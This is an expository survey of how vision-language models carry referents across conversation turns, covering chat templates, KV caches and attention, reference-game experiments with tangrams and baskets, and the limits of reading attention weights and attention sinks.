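# How multimodal language models use earlier conversation turns to track referents

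## What a model keeps from earlier turns

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. A user can send it a photo, discuss the photo over several messages, and then ask about "it" or "the one I mentioned". To answer, the model has to connect that phrase to one object in the photo, and often to a later comment about that object. It can use only the current message and what it keeps from earlier turns, where a turn is one message from the user or the assistant.

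In linguistics, the referent of an expression is the object, region or image that the expression picks out. A pronoun such as "it" or "mine" describes little by itself and takes its meaning from an earlier expression, called its antecedent. Coreference is the relation between two expressions that have the same referent. Willemsen, Qian and Skantze (2023), in *Resolving References in Visually-Grounded Dialogue via Text Generation*, give an example in which two people are discussing pictures of fruit. One mentions "the shiny one", and the other asks whether that means "that red one". A red apple and a red strawberry both fit, and only the word "apple", used earlier in the conversation, shows which one is meant.

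Their system resolved such expressions in two separate stages. A fine-tuned language model used the dialogue to write a full description of the referent ("the shiny red apple"), and a second model matched that description to a picture without access to the dialogue. Current VLMs do both jobs inside one network. The code doesn't show where in the network "that red one" gets its referent, so researchers have to run experiments on the network's internal states to find out.

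In this section's running example, a user sends a photo of a red mug on the left and a green mug on the right, and writes "mine is the one on the left". The assistant replies, and two turns after the photo the user asks "what colour is mine?" To answer correctly, the model must link "mine" to the left mug, and the left mug to red. The user's words supply the first link, but the second is only in the picture unless the assistant's reply mentioned the colour.

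### From a conversation to one row of tokens

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages. Hugging Face's *Chat message patterns* documents a format in which each message has a role and a content field, and the content can mix images with text. A chat template then flattens the list into a single string. Qwen's template puts a marker and the role before each message and another marker after it. A sample template in AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* also inserts a placeholder for each image, between markers that open and close the visual part. The network therefore receives one long row of tokens, including a few markers, rather than each turn as a separate object.

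Chat templates can also remove text from earlier turns. The Qwen3 language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the template strips the reasoning blocks from all replies before the latest ordinary user message. If a VLM with such a template reasoned "the left mug is red" but replied only "Nice mug!", the word "red" would be missing from its input when the user asked the next question.

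A vision encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes vectors for them. A small network, the projector, then maps these to vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. The resulting vectors, called image tokens, go into the row. In Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the projector merges each 2×2 block of encoder features into one image token, so the number of tokens depends on the size of the picture. The model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the image tokens' states in the first three language-model layers. Gemma 3 uses a fixed 256 tokens per image. In both models, the red mug is usually represented by a group of neighbouring tokens rather than a single one.

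### Layers, heads and the KV cache

The row then passes through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-VL-8B). Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Part of the output comes from a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The rest comes from attention, the only step in which a position receives information from other positions.

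Several attention heads work side by side in each layer. For every position *i*, a head computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* from the residual stream. Its output at position *i* is a weighted sum of values:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the key vectors. The weight *a* is large where the query at *i* matches the key at *j*. Both sums stop at *i* because of the causal mask, which keeps each token from reading later ones. The mask also lets the software compute a token's keys and values once and store them in the KV cache for all later tokens to read.

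Each new message in a conversation extends the cache. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this setup, with the model encoding the image once, in the first turn. A system that recomputes everything at each message gets the same states, apart from rounding differences, as long as the earlier text has not changed.

The cache has separate entries for each layer, and a token at a given layer can attend only to that layer's entries. At layer 20, a question token attends to the layer-20 keys and values of the mug's image tokens and of the word "left". If information appears in the state of "left" only in the late layers, the question tokens cannot use it in their early layers.

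Some of the image values a model caches are good enough to find an object from its description. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested this without any conversation in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. They compared a referring phrase's vector with the image value vectors of a single head and selected the best-matching patches as the region. On RefCOCO, a benchmark of such phrases, the best head in LLaVA-OneVision 7B reached an overlap score of 64.8, against 59.6 for the image tokens as they enter the language model. The 64.8 is a generous figure because it is the best over all heads and layers.

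Lei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just MLPs*, found a hint that text uses the image tokens mostly as stored information. They removed all attention and feed-forward computation at the image positions in Qwen3-VL-4B and had small adapters compute each layer's image states directly from the initial image tokens. The average over nine single-question benchmarks fell from 80.1 to 74.4, which is a real loss but a modest one for so large a change.

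### What a later question cannot change

Because of the causal mask, an image token's new state at the first layer depends only on that token and earlier ones. Each further layer combines only states for which this already holds. So at every layer, the photo's states depend only on the photo and what came before it, and later text cannot change them. When the user asks "what colour is mine?", the left mug's keys and values are the same as they were before anyone had claimed a mug. The model must therefore link "mine" to the left mug at later tokens, which could be those of "mine is the one on the left", the assistant's reply, the question or the answer.

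Text that comes before an image can change how the model represents that image. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, compared the states of image tokens in a prompt with the states of the same image shown alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. With the question after the image, the mean similarity was 0.91, and they attribute the remaining difference to the system prompt, which preceded the image. With the question first, the mean fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, found that text placed first changes the states of the image tokens for the object it asks about. Both studies used prompts with a single question.

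The order of turns therefore matters. If the user says "mine is the one on the left" and then sends a second photo of the mugs, the model encodes the second photo with that sentence in its context, but the first photo's states don't change.

Some models relax the causal mask. Gemma 3 lets the tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions but stays causal elsewhere. Its image tokens therefore still cannot attend to a question that follows, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out. The same paper describes T5Gemma 2, which passes the image and text prompt together through an encoder without a causal mask. According to *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), PaliGemma allows attention in both directions among the image, the system prompt and the task text. In T5Gemma 2 and PaliGemma, a new question can change the image states only if the model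 encodes the image again together with that question.

### Models that keep less

In many recent models, only some layers can attend to the whole conversation. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers use a sliding window, in which each token attends only to recent tokens. Once the first turn falls outside that window, only the remaining full-attention layers can attend to it directly.

Qwen3.5 replaces three of every four attention layers with recurrent ones. According to *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026), each recurrent layer stores a fixed-size matrix, which it updates at each token, and a short window of recent inputs. It doesn't keep a separate entry for each earlier token.

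Two sets of experiments suggest that these hybrids, too, store referents in the KV cache. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a text, then kept only the KV cache or only the recurrent state before asking about the text. With the KV cache alone, the models retrieved items from a small dictionary or list at 64–98% of their normal accuracy. With the recurrent state alone they retrieved none, although that state did preserve the language and persona the text had called for. The recurrent state also blended items, so that after a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", the models became prone to accept "sunlight" as one of the words. A similar error with the mugs would leave the model unable to tell them apart, since it needs to remember which color goes with which side.

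Those tests used only text. Lei and colleagues ran a comparable test with images, asking Qwen3.5-4B single questions. Removing the image's contribution from the recurrent state in all 24 recurrent layers had a limited effect. Blocking attention from text tokens to the image in two of the eight full-attention layers, 11 and 15, lowered performance substantially, while blocking it in the other six lowered performance much less. Neither study followed a referent across turns.

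### Four ways to "red"

When the model answers "red", the colour could have come by any of four routes.

- **Reading the image again.** The question or answer tokens use the word "left" to work out which mug "mine" is, attend to that mug's image tokens and take the colour from there. Attention from question or answer tokens straight to image tokens is direct image access.
- **Reading words already said.** If the assistant had replied "The red one, got it", the colour would be a verbalised fact, a visual fact that an earlier turn has put into words, and the model could copy it without the picture.
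- **Reading unspoken visual information in text states.** The tokens of "the one on the left" came after the photo and could attend to it. Their states may contain red although nobody wrote the word. This is a text-mediated path: visual information reaches the answer through text tokens that read the image earlier.
- **Following a pointer.** Those same tokens may contain where the mug is and nothing about its colour. A later token picks up the location and uses it to look in the right part of the image.

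The second route may be unavailable even when the earlier turn is correct. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, wrote follow-up questions for such cases. A model first answers "lower left" when asked which quadrant holds the only yellow star, and is then asked how many green objects that quadrant contains. The first answer is correct but names no colours. The assistant's reply "Nice mug!" in the mug conversation also names no colour.

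Attention weights alone don't show what a model keeps from an earlier turn, because the weight *a* gives the share of a value that enters the sum, not what the value contains. Suppose the first turn contains a photo and the words "mine is the one on the left", and a plot shows that the answer token attends strongly to "left". The head may be fetching the plain meaning of the word as a first step towards reading the image again. It may instead be fetching a pointer to the object, or the object's colour, red, which the words don't mention.

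Attention weight on the image is hardly easier to interpret. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested ten VLMs on single questions. In seven of them, a few image tokens away from the object in question received between a quarter and four fifths of all attention to the image. In the four of these seven that use full attention throughout, removing the extra attention to those tokens changed accuracy by at most three points. In Gemma-4, by contrast, such tokens do contribute content to the layer's output. A small weight can also mislead, because the answer token may get the colour from question tokens that took it from the image a few layers earlier.

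Researchers therefore use attention plots alongside other tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the colour of the user's mug, from a model's internal states. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another and measures how the answer changes. Attention knockout blocks certain tokens from attending to others and measures how much performance drops. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. On a third of the art-style questions in the BLINK benchmark, Liu and colleagues found the right visual information inside the language model, but its output did not reflect it.

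An image-KV swap is a form of patching that suits the mugs example particularly well. It replaces the cached keys and values of one image with those of another and leaves the text states unchanged. We could make either of two swaps just before "what colour is mine?" The first uses a photo with the two mugs' colours exchanged. The second uses a photo in which the red mug stays where it was and a blue mug stands further to the left. If the model relied on one route alone, it should answer as follows.

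| Route | Colours exchanged | Blue mug added further left |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the image again | green | blue |
| Reading words already said | red | red |
| Reading unspoken visual information in text states | red | red |
| Following a pointer to the old position | green | red |

The second and third routes give the same answers here but differ in whether anybody had written "red". Real models may also combine routes or fall back on one when an experimenter blocks another. Osaka and colleagues therefore caution that when a knockout does not reduce accuracy, the image information may still be present and in use.

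## Reference games that vary the conversation history

In the mug conversation, "mine" refers to the left mug only because the user said so two turns earlier. Psycholinguists have studied expressions like this for over four decades with the repeated reference game. In its usual form, as *TRACE* (2026) describes it, two players see the same pictures in different orders. The director describes one, and the matcher has to find it. The players go through the set again in each round, so every picture becomes the target several times.

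The pictures are often tangrams, silhouettes made of a few geometric shapes. They have no ready names, so the director has to invent them, and the invented names get shorter over the rounds. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, give the example of "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur", which becomes "the dinosaur". In the human games they analysed, the director used 29 words on average the first time a piece was the target and 15 the second time. Such a shortened label is a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular partners about how to refer to an object. Strictly speaking, a convention holds for a whole community, but many papers on language models also call pacts conventions.

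A person who missed the early rounds has trouble with such labels. "The dinosaur" may fit several silhouettes, and only the long first description shows which one is meant. In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a 1989 experiment by Michael Schober and Herbert Clark in which people listened to recorded games. Those who listened from the start matched about 80% of the cards in round one and about 90% by round four. Those who began at round three matched only 68–73%, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

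Some of the improvement over rounds might just be practice. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) reports a test of this with 151 pairs of people. Five tangrams were the target in every block, and five others were the target only once. Players chose faster as the game went on, but sped up more for the repeated tangrams.

### Changing the history but not the question

If a VLM understands "the dinosaur" from the conversation, its accuracy should depend on which conversation it has read. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open-weight models: Kimi VL A3B, Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 VL 32B. The researchers used ten recorded human games, each with 12 tangrams and six rounds. The prompt began with one image of all 12 tangrams, labelled A to L, and continued with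 the earlier trials as a chat, with the players' messages as user turns and the correct letters as assistant turns. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that the model assigned to the correct letter after the final description, which would be 0.083 for random guessing.

The researchers feed the model fixed text in place of its own answers, a form of teacher forcing, so that different runs can share the same history. They could then change the history without changing the tested description.

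| Earlier trials in the prompt | Accuracy of the models |
|---|---|
| Same game, original order | rises quickly to about 0.8 |
| Same game, shuffled | generally below the original order |
| Same game, reversed | above the shuffled order |
| Same game, minus all trials on the tested tangram | low |
| One or more other games | 0.3–0.5 |
| None | slightly above guessing |

The histories from other games are the most useful control because they have the same format and roughly the same length as the real history, cover the same tangrams and include correct answers. So to reach 0.8, the models needed the labels that these particular players had agreed on, not just a longer prompt or familiarity with the task.

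The models also needed an earlier mention of the target tangram. By the later rounds, the history without the target's own trials still included mentions of the other eleven tangrams, so a model could in principle have found the target by elimination, but accuracy stayed low.

Order had a smaller effect. Both the models and people who read the transcripts did worse with the shuffled order than with the original one. The models did better with the reversed order than with the shuffled one, but people didn't. Tan and colleagues suggest that models are better than people at working back from a short label to the long description.

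The human readers, about 100 per condition, did well from the first round, while the models did much worse in that round. The models then learned faster, but they had the advantage of a prompt that gave the correct letter for every past trial, while people learned only whether their own choice had been right. Models and people also found different trials hard. With the original order, the correlation between a model's accuracy and people's accuracy across trials was 0.10–0.27, compared with 0.42 between two halves of the human group. Unlike the other models, Qwen 2.5 got much worse in later rounds, possibly because it handles long prompts badly.

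In an ordinary chat, the history includes the model's own mistakes. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) tests five VLMs both with the running dialogue and with each question in isolation. With the dialogue, one standard measure of hallucination rose by 11.7 percentage points, and the answers covered less of the image, because the models tended to repeat and extend their earlier claims. The 0.8 in Tan and colleagues' test therefore applies to a history in which every answer is correct.

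### Copying the old letter

In that test, each tangram kept its letter for the whole game. Suppose an early message calls tangram F "the dinosaur" and the reply is "F". When "the dinosaur" comes up again, a model can match the words to the earlier message, find the old reply and correctly answer "F" without using the picture.

To test how well the models could do with text alone, Tan and colleagues reran everything without the picture. In the first round, all the models fell to chance or close to it, so they needed the picture at that stage. Over the whole test, most models scored lower without the picture, but Llama 3.2 scored higher in most cases, which suggests that the text was enough for that model at least.

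Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, had already found a way to block the shortcut. Their matcher chose among four similar images over 24 trials, six for each image, while reading messages from recorded human directors. They varied what GPT-4 saw:

- **No history.** Each trial came alone. Accuracy slipped from 87.5% in the first round to 83.8% in the last, as the human labels got shorter and harder to interpret.
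- **Images shown once, with fixed labels.** GPT-4 reached 100%, about the same as people.
- **Images shown again at every trial, in a new order with new labels.** Accuracy went from 88.9% to 91.2%, and the researchers found no significant upward trend.

When the labels change, the matcher can't reuse the old letter, so it has to work out which image the earlier message described and then find that image in its new position. In the last round, GPT-4 scored 7.4 points higher with this reshuffled history than with no history. That difference is the best estimate from these tests of how much history helps when the matcher can't copy old letters, and it's much smaller than the gain with fixed labels.

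The reshuffled prompts were also much longer, with up to 96 images by the end, which alone could have lowered the score. Hua and Artzi therefore added a version that showed the images at every trial but kept their order and labels. GPT-4 did about as well on this version as when the images appeared once, so the changing labels caused its lower score. IDEFICS, an older open model, also struggled with the number of images.

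### Listening in on other people

Wang, Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to Schober and Clark's, in which they reshuffled the pictures each round. Seven models read the transcripts of ten human pairs who had matched photos of baskets and of dogs over four rounds. In each round, the model saw 13 numbered pictures and had to list the director's ten targets in order. The human matchers had made no mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average score in any round, 76.5%, and the highest for an open-weight model was 42.8%.

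The results are slightly more positive than the researchers' conclusion that the models fail to improve consistently as they hear more of the same pair. Starting from round one, GPT-4o gained 1.9 points per round on baskets and 3.4 on dogs, and Gemini gained 2.6 and 3.5. All four trends were statistically significant. Schober and Clark's listeners went from about 80% to about 90% in three steps, a similar slope from a much higher starting point, though with different materials. The trends were less consistent when the models joined at round two or three, but a model that joins at round three has only two rounds in which to show a trend. Several open-weight results were flat or falling.

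Follow-up tests on GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 VL 32B suggest that transcript length is part of the problem. When the models received one object's description at a time in round one, GPT-4o gained 15.8 points on dogs, and Qwen gained 17.0 on baskets and 13.4 on dogs. When they received all four transcripts at once, accuracy fell from round two onwards, by as much as 25.8 points for GPT-4o in round four. The difficulty of handling all the extra text outweighed its benefit, even though text from the same pair should have made the late labels easier to understand.

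Two other follow-ups help explain why these models improved so much less than those in Tan and colleagues' test. Telling the models the correct answers after each round made no significant difference, and keeping the pictures in the same arrangement didn't help either. But each follow-up made only one of these changes. Copying old answers couldn't work in the first because the pictures were rearranged, and it could fail in the second because, without feedback, the old answers may be wrong. Tan and colleagues' models had both fixed letters and correct answers, so they could copy from earlier rounds.

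### Agreement without a shared past

When two players use the same word for a picture, one may have picked it up from the other, or both may have seen a shape with three prongs and thought "crown". Counting shared words can't distinguish these cases, because the picture's most noticeable features make both players more likely to describe it the same way.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues had pairs of GPT-5 agents play a tangram game with 20 pieces on the board, and compared 45 such pairs with 42 human pairs from an existing corpus, KTH Tangrams. They built pseudo-pairs to separate overlap caused by a shared past from overlap caused by the look of the shape or the players' general style. Each pseudo-pair matched a round from one pair with a round from another that had the same target, came at about the same point in the game and, where possible, had a similar number of turns and the same outcome.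 Both contributors had described the shape before, but never to each other, so any overlap between them could not come from a shared past.

Among people, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in pseudo-pairs, whose members had not talked to each other. Among the GPT-5 agents, the average share of such turns was about the same in real pairs (97.9%) and pseudo-pairs (98.2%).

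This measure has a weakness, which the researchers partly acknowledge. GPT-5 wrote about 59 tokens per turn, against 7 for people, and a message that long will nearly always contain some shared phrase. With both figures close to 100%, a real difference would have been very hard to detect. A second measure, which counts the amount of shared material in each round, did put the real agent pairs slightly above the pseudo-pairs in the middle of the game.

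People shortened their descriptions of a piece by 47% between the first and second mention, while GPT-5 shortened its descriptions by 4%, from 71.7 words to 69.1. The agents had fewer chances to shorten their descriptions later, because a session ended as soon as one of them leaked a piece's label, but the difference had already appeared by the second mention.

GPT-5 seems to use the history to understand descriptions, but not to shorten its own. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 players describe ten tangrams to each other over five blocks. The GPT-5 pairs' accuracy rose from 56% to 99% by block four, while human pairs went from 81% to 93%. Both GPT-5 players had the same vocabulary and habits from the first message, so something in the earlier trials or the feedback must have helped the matcher improve. The GPT-5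 players' messages barely shrank, from 58 words to 56.

### What could be shared and what has been settled

A matcher can also get the right answer because the picture leaves only one sensible candidate, whatever the speakers have agreed. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2026) separated the effect of the picture from that of the speakers' agreement, using dialogues from the HCRC MapTask corpus. In each dialogue, one person guides another along a route. Each has a map that the other can't see, and the maps deliberately differ. In one case, the guide's map has two parked vans and the follower's has one. When the guide says "the parked van", they have different vans in mind, and neither notices.

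The corpus annotations record what each person took an expression to mean, for 13,077 expressions in 128 dialogues. Li and colleagues gave a VLM part of a dialogue with one expression marked and asked a single yes-or-no question about whether the two people currently meant the same landmark. The model took no part in the conversation itself. The researchers varied how much of the dialogue and what information about the maps it received.

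Most of the results come from Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows its answers when given the dialogue from the beginning through the end of the current stretch of the route.

| Map information | Answered "yes" | Correct when the two people agreed | Correct when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 59% | 68% |
| Both real maps | 73% | 82% | 52% |
| Written list of map differences | 72% | 81% | 53% |
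| Blank images | 18% | 22% | 91% |
| Maps from an unrelated pair | 19% | 22% | 88% |

Real maps made the model better at recognising agreement but worse at noticing when there was none. The presence of images alone doesn't cause this, since blank and unrelated maps pushed the model strongly towards "no". The written list shows that the information doesn't have to come through image tokens either. The model seems to respond to the content of the maps. If a landmark is on both, it tends to assume that the two people have agreed on it.

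Overall accuracy with both maps was 73.7%. The two people agreed in 72.1% of cases, so a model that always answered "yes" would have done nearly as well.

The effect of history was modest. Adding only the earlier dialogue, with nothing after the marked expression, raised the F1 score (averaged over the two answers) from 0.439 to 0.532 without maps, and from 0.593 to 0.630 with both maps. Li and colleagues think the model relies on the maps and so uses the dialogue less. The scores fit that explanation, but a higher starting score also leaves less room to improve. They also found that with both maps, the share of "yes" answers rose from 55% for landmarks mentioned once to 79% for those mentioned nine or more times. Accuracy rose too, but people usually agree about a landmark they keep mentioning, so a model that answered "yes" more often for such landmarks would show the same rise without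 tracking what people said.

Among the other models, Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 3 4B shifted towards "yes" when given the maps, Qwen3-VL-4B shifted towards "no", and Gemma 3 12B rarely answered "yes". The bias is specific to particular models and differs even between sizes within one family.

### When a prompt or training changes the result

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5.2 play as director or matcher in every combination, over four rounds with 12 baskets. Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%. GPT-5.2 pairs dropped from 92% to 77%, and their descriptions stayed long. When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, accuracy fell by about 15 points per round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked.

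This looks like the opposite of what Jones and colleagues found, and some researchers from both teams investigated why together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran the basket game for five rounds with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest model at the time, and compared two prompts. The implicit prompt asked the director to be concise but informative. The explicit prompt told it to make its descriptions as short as possible and to use only one or two words in later rounds.

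Both models stayed wordy with the implicit prompt. With the explicit prompt, GPT-5.5 went from 58.8 words for all 12 baskets in round one to 32.7 in round five, or under three words per basket. By then it was only reusing its earlier words, and its accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2 also became brief but ended at 92.5% accuracy. Vague short labels such as "dark round basket" caused some of the errors. The researchers think the models shortened their messages because the prompt told them to, which seems right, though the two prompts also differed in output format and other rules. Hua and Artzi had found the same thing with 2024 models, which needed detailed instructions to both shorten their messages and stick to the same words.

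In the earlier basket study, the prompt contained the text of past rounds but not their pictures. A model could read that "the tall hamper" had gone into slot nine, but couldn't see which basket that was. In the follow-up, Zeng, Paige and colleagues also put a picture of each past round, with correct and incorrect placements marked, next to that round's transcript in the prompt. Accuracy was now high with both prompts. The missing pictures may well have caused the earlier decline, but the researchers also corrected the code and changed other details, so the results don't establish this.

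Short labels don't guarantee understanding, either, because a label like "leaping dancer" helps only if the partner also sees a dancer in the shape. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 a similar explicit prompt and paired it with people. Its messages became as short as human ones and accuracy improved a little, but these mixed pairs still did clearly worse than human pairs.

Training can produce the behaviour without an instruction. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, had a director model, based on Gemma 3 12B, play simulated games with a matcher model. At each trial they sampled four descriptions *u* of the same target *c*, and the matcher made a guess *l* from each. From this set of samples *V*, they selected the shortest description that worked:

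$$t^* = \arg\min_{t \in V,\; l(t) = c(t)} |u(t)|$$

They then trained the director to prefer this description to every sample that was longer or led to a wrong guess. The training compares only descriptions for the same trial, so it doesn't reward the director for reusing old words or for writing less than it did last time. But the matcher can read the earlier trials, so a short label presumably works more often late in a game than at the start, and the director can learn to take advantage of that.

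With human matchers, the trained director's messages shrank by 41% over a game with photos, and success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, the messages shrank by 29% and success rose by 27%. The training criterion needed to include both success and brevity. A director trained only on success wrote slightly longer messages as the game went on. When the director was trained only on brevity, its matcher, in this case GPT-5-mini, performed close to chance.

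Vaduguru and colleagues also had to deal with the copying shortcut. Just before each guess, they showed the matcher the images again in a new order, so that repeating an old label would not help. Accuracy was poor at first, and they had to fine-tune the matcher to handle the change. Like Hua and Artzi's results, this suggests that models are much better at repeating an old answer than at finding the same image under a new label.

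### What the scores leave open

All of these tests change the input and observe the answer. In Tan and colleagues' normal prompt, the descriptions come after the picture, so their cached states may contain information about the shape. The text-only run deletes the picture, which removes both the image tokens and any information the descriptions had picked up from them. If accuracy drops, the answer might have depended on direct access to the image, on image information carried by the descriptions, or on both.

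The result is just as hard to interpret when accuracy doesn't drop. Llama's high score without the picture shows that the text contains enough information to answer, but Llama may not rely on the text when the picture is there.

Reshuffling the images prevents the model from succeeding by copying an earlier letter, but it could still choose correctly in several other ways. When it processes "the dinosaur", it might retrieve the shape's appearance from the internal states of the earlier description. It might use the phrase to locate the old image, then compare that image with the new ones. Or it might pick the shape that looks most like a dinosaur without using the history. Editing the history can't isolate any one of these methods, because the edit changes the internal state of every later token.

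A model may score poorly because it lacks information about the earlier labels or because it has the information but doesn't use it. GPT-5.5 wrote long descriptions under one prompt and two-word labels under another, so the long descriptions weren't evidence that it couldn't retrieve the earlier labels. To distinguish the two causes, researchers have to examine the model's internal states. They can't do that with GPT-5, whose weights are not public, so these experiments use open-weight models such as Qwen and Gemma, some of which did much worse at these games.

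## What attention weights show and miss

Attention weights are the easiest of a model's internal quantities to inspect. Researchers can draw them over the photo as a heat map and see which patches a word attended to. In the mug conversation, they could check whether "mine" in "what colour is mine?" attends to the left mug. Engineers use the same weights to decide which parts of an old image to drop from the KV cache. Both uses assume that heavily attended tokens matter and that the others don't.

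### Adding up attention

Each attention weight *a* comes from a score for how well the query at token *i* matches the key at an earlier token *j*. The head exponentiates these scores and divides each by their sum. A photo, a region of it or an earlier message is a set of tokens *G*, and its share of token *i*'s attention is the sum of the weights:

$$A_i(G) = \sum_{j \in G} a_{ij}$$

Researchers usually average this share over heads and layers, and often over all the tokens of a question too.

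Summing attention over a set of tokens favours large sets. Suppose a photo of 1,000 tokens gets 20% of the attention and the seven words "mine is the one on the left" get 7%. The photo has the larger total, even though each word gets, on average, fifty times as much attention as each image token.

Shares are also hard to compare between turns, because the weights add up to one. Suppose the exponentiated scores of the photo's tokens sum to 20, and those of all other tokens also sum to 20. The photo then gets half of the attention. If later messages add another 60, its share drops to a fifth, although its own scores haven't changed. *Make Each Token Count* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls this attention dilution and proves a bound which implies that if *n* irrelevant tokens score within Δ of a single useful one, the useful token's weight is at most 1/(1 + *n*e^−Δ).

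Dividing each region's share by the image's total removes this effect, but it can change which region ranks first. In the invented example below, the two mugs make up the whole image.

| | Left mug | Right mug |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attention, layer 10 | 10% | 30% |
| Share of all attention, layer 20 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Average of the two layers | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| Average after dividing by each layer's image total | 57.5% | 42.5% |

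The plain average puts the right mug first because layer 10 attends to the image twenty times as much as layer 20 does. After the division, both layers count equally and the left mug comes first. Both rankings are valid, but the weights alone don't show whether layer 20 is where the model picks out the mug or whether the 2% of its attention that goes to the image is too little to matter.

### Following attention through an answer

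Another way to normalise attention is to measure how far it departs from its average. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) summed attention separately over the image, the instruction, the other text in the prompt and the words generated so far. They then subtracted from each sum its mean over all generation steps and examples. The differences show when a model attends to one of these sources more than usual.

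The main task combined a photo of a fruit with an unrelated maths puzzle, and the model had to name the fruit, then solve the puzzle, in one reply. Each test used a single prompt, so the results describe one answer and not a conversation. In two sizes each of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL, attention to the image peaked at the fruit's name, and attention to the puzzle peaked at the number. Attention to the instruction rose at the start and again when the model switched tasks. Attention to the model's own words grew throughout. When the instruction put the puzzle first, the peaks came in the opposite order.

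The researchers then tested whether the peak in attention to the image affected the model's answers. When they blocked all later tokens from attending to the image while the model was producing the fruit's name, LLaVA-OneVision 7B's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 15.0%. The same block during the words "The fruit in the image is" did not lower accuracy, so the peak did mark the point at which the model needed the image.

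However, the answer token's attention doesn't show all the visual information the model uses. When Gupta and colleagues blocked only the token being generated from attending to the image, the same model still named 33.4% of the fruits, presumably because words after the image had already picked up some visual information. Qwen2.5-VL 7B showed the same pattern, but the two smaller models didn't. The timing is also inexact, since attention to the image stays high for one more step after "strawberry", when the model processes that word as input.

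The image's share of attention tends to fall over the course of a longer answer. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that on four benchmarks, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the generated text rose. Dilution may explain some of this, since attention is spread over more tokens as the answer grows. But attention to the image can rise again, as it did for the second answer when Gupta and colleagues asked two questions about one chart in a single prompt.

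### Attention sinks

In these plots, the marker that opens the prompt got about 30% of the attention at every step, although it has no content of its own. Blocking it did no harm, and LLaVA-OneVision 7B even named more of the fruits correctly (71.1%). Such a token is called an attention sink, because it attracts a lot of attention whatever the text or image is about. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. Attending to a sink adds little to the head's output because the sink's value vector is close to zero.

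Image tokens can be sinks too. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the same few irrelevant patches, mostly in the background, whether the word was "knife" or "cup". The residual-stream vectors for these patches had extremely large values in two of about 4,096 dimensions (1415 and 2533), as did the vector for the token that opens the text. The researchers could therefore identify sinks without looking at attention. They divided each vector by its root-mean-square size and counted a token as a sink if its value in either dimension reached 20.

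Blocking text tokens from reading these patches hardly changed the model's scores, while blocking the same number of random patches lowered them considerably. Kang and colleagues also measured each token's contribution, which is the length of the vector that it adds to the reader's residual stream:

$$c_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\, v_j W_O \rVert$$

Here *W_O* is the matrix that maps the head's output back into the residual stream. The sinks had high weights but small contributions, so *c* is a better guide than *a*. However, *c* still doesn't show whether later layers use what the token added.

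Deleting sinks from a heat map doesn't reveal which content the model was attending to. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) points out that lowering one token's score leaves the ratios among all the others unchanged. Suppose the opening marker, a text sink, has 60% of the attention, a sink in the image has 30%, and the left mug has 2%. Without the image sink, the marker rises to 86% and the mug only to 3%. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports this pattern in full-attention VLMs, where the freed attention went to the text sink rather than the object in question.

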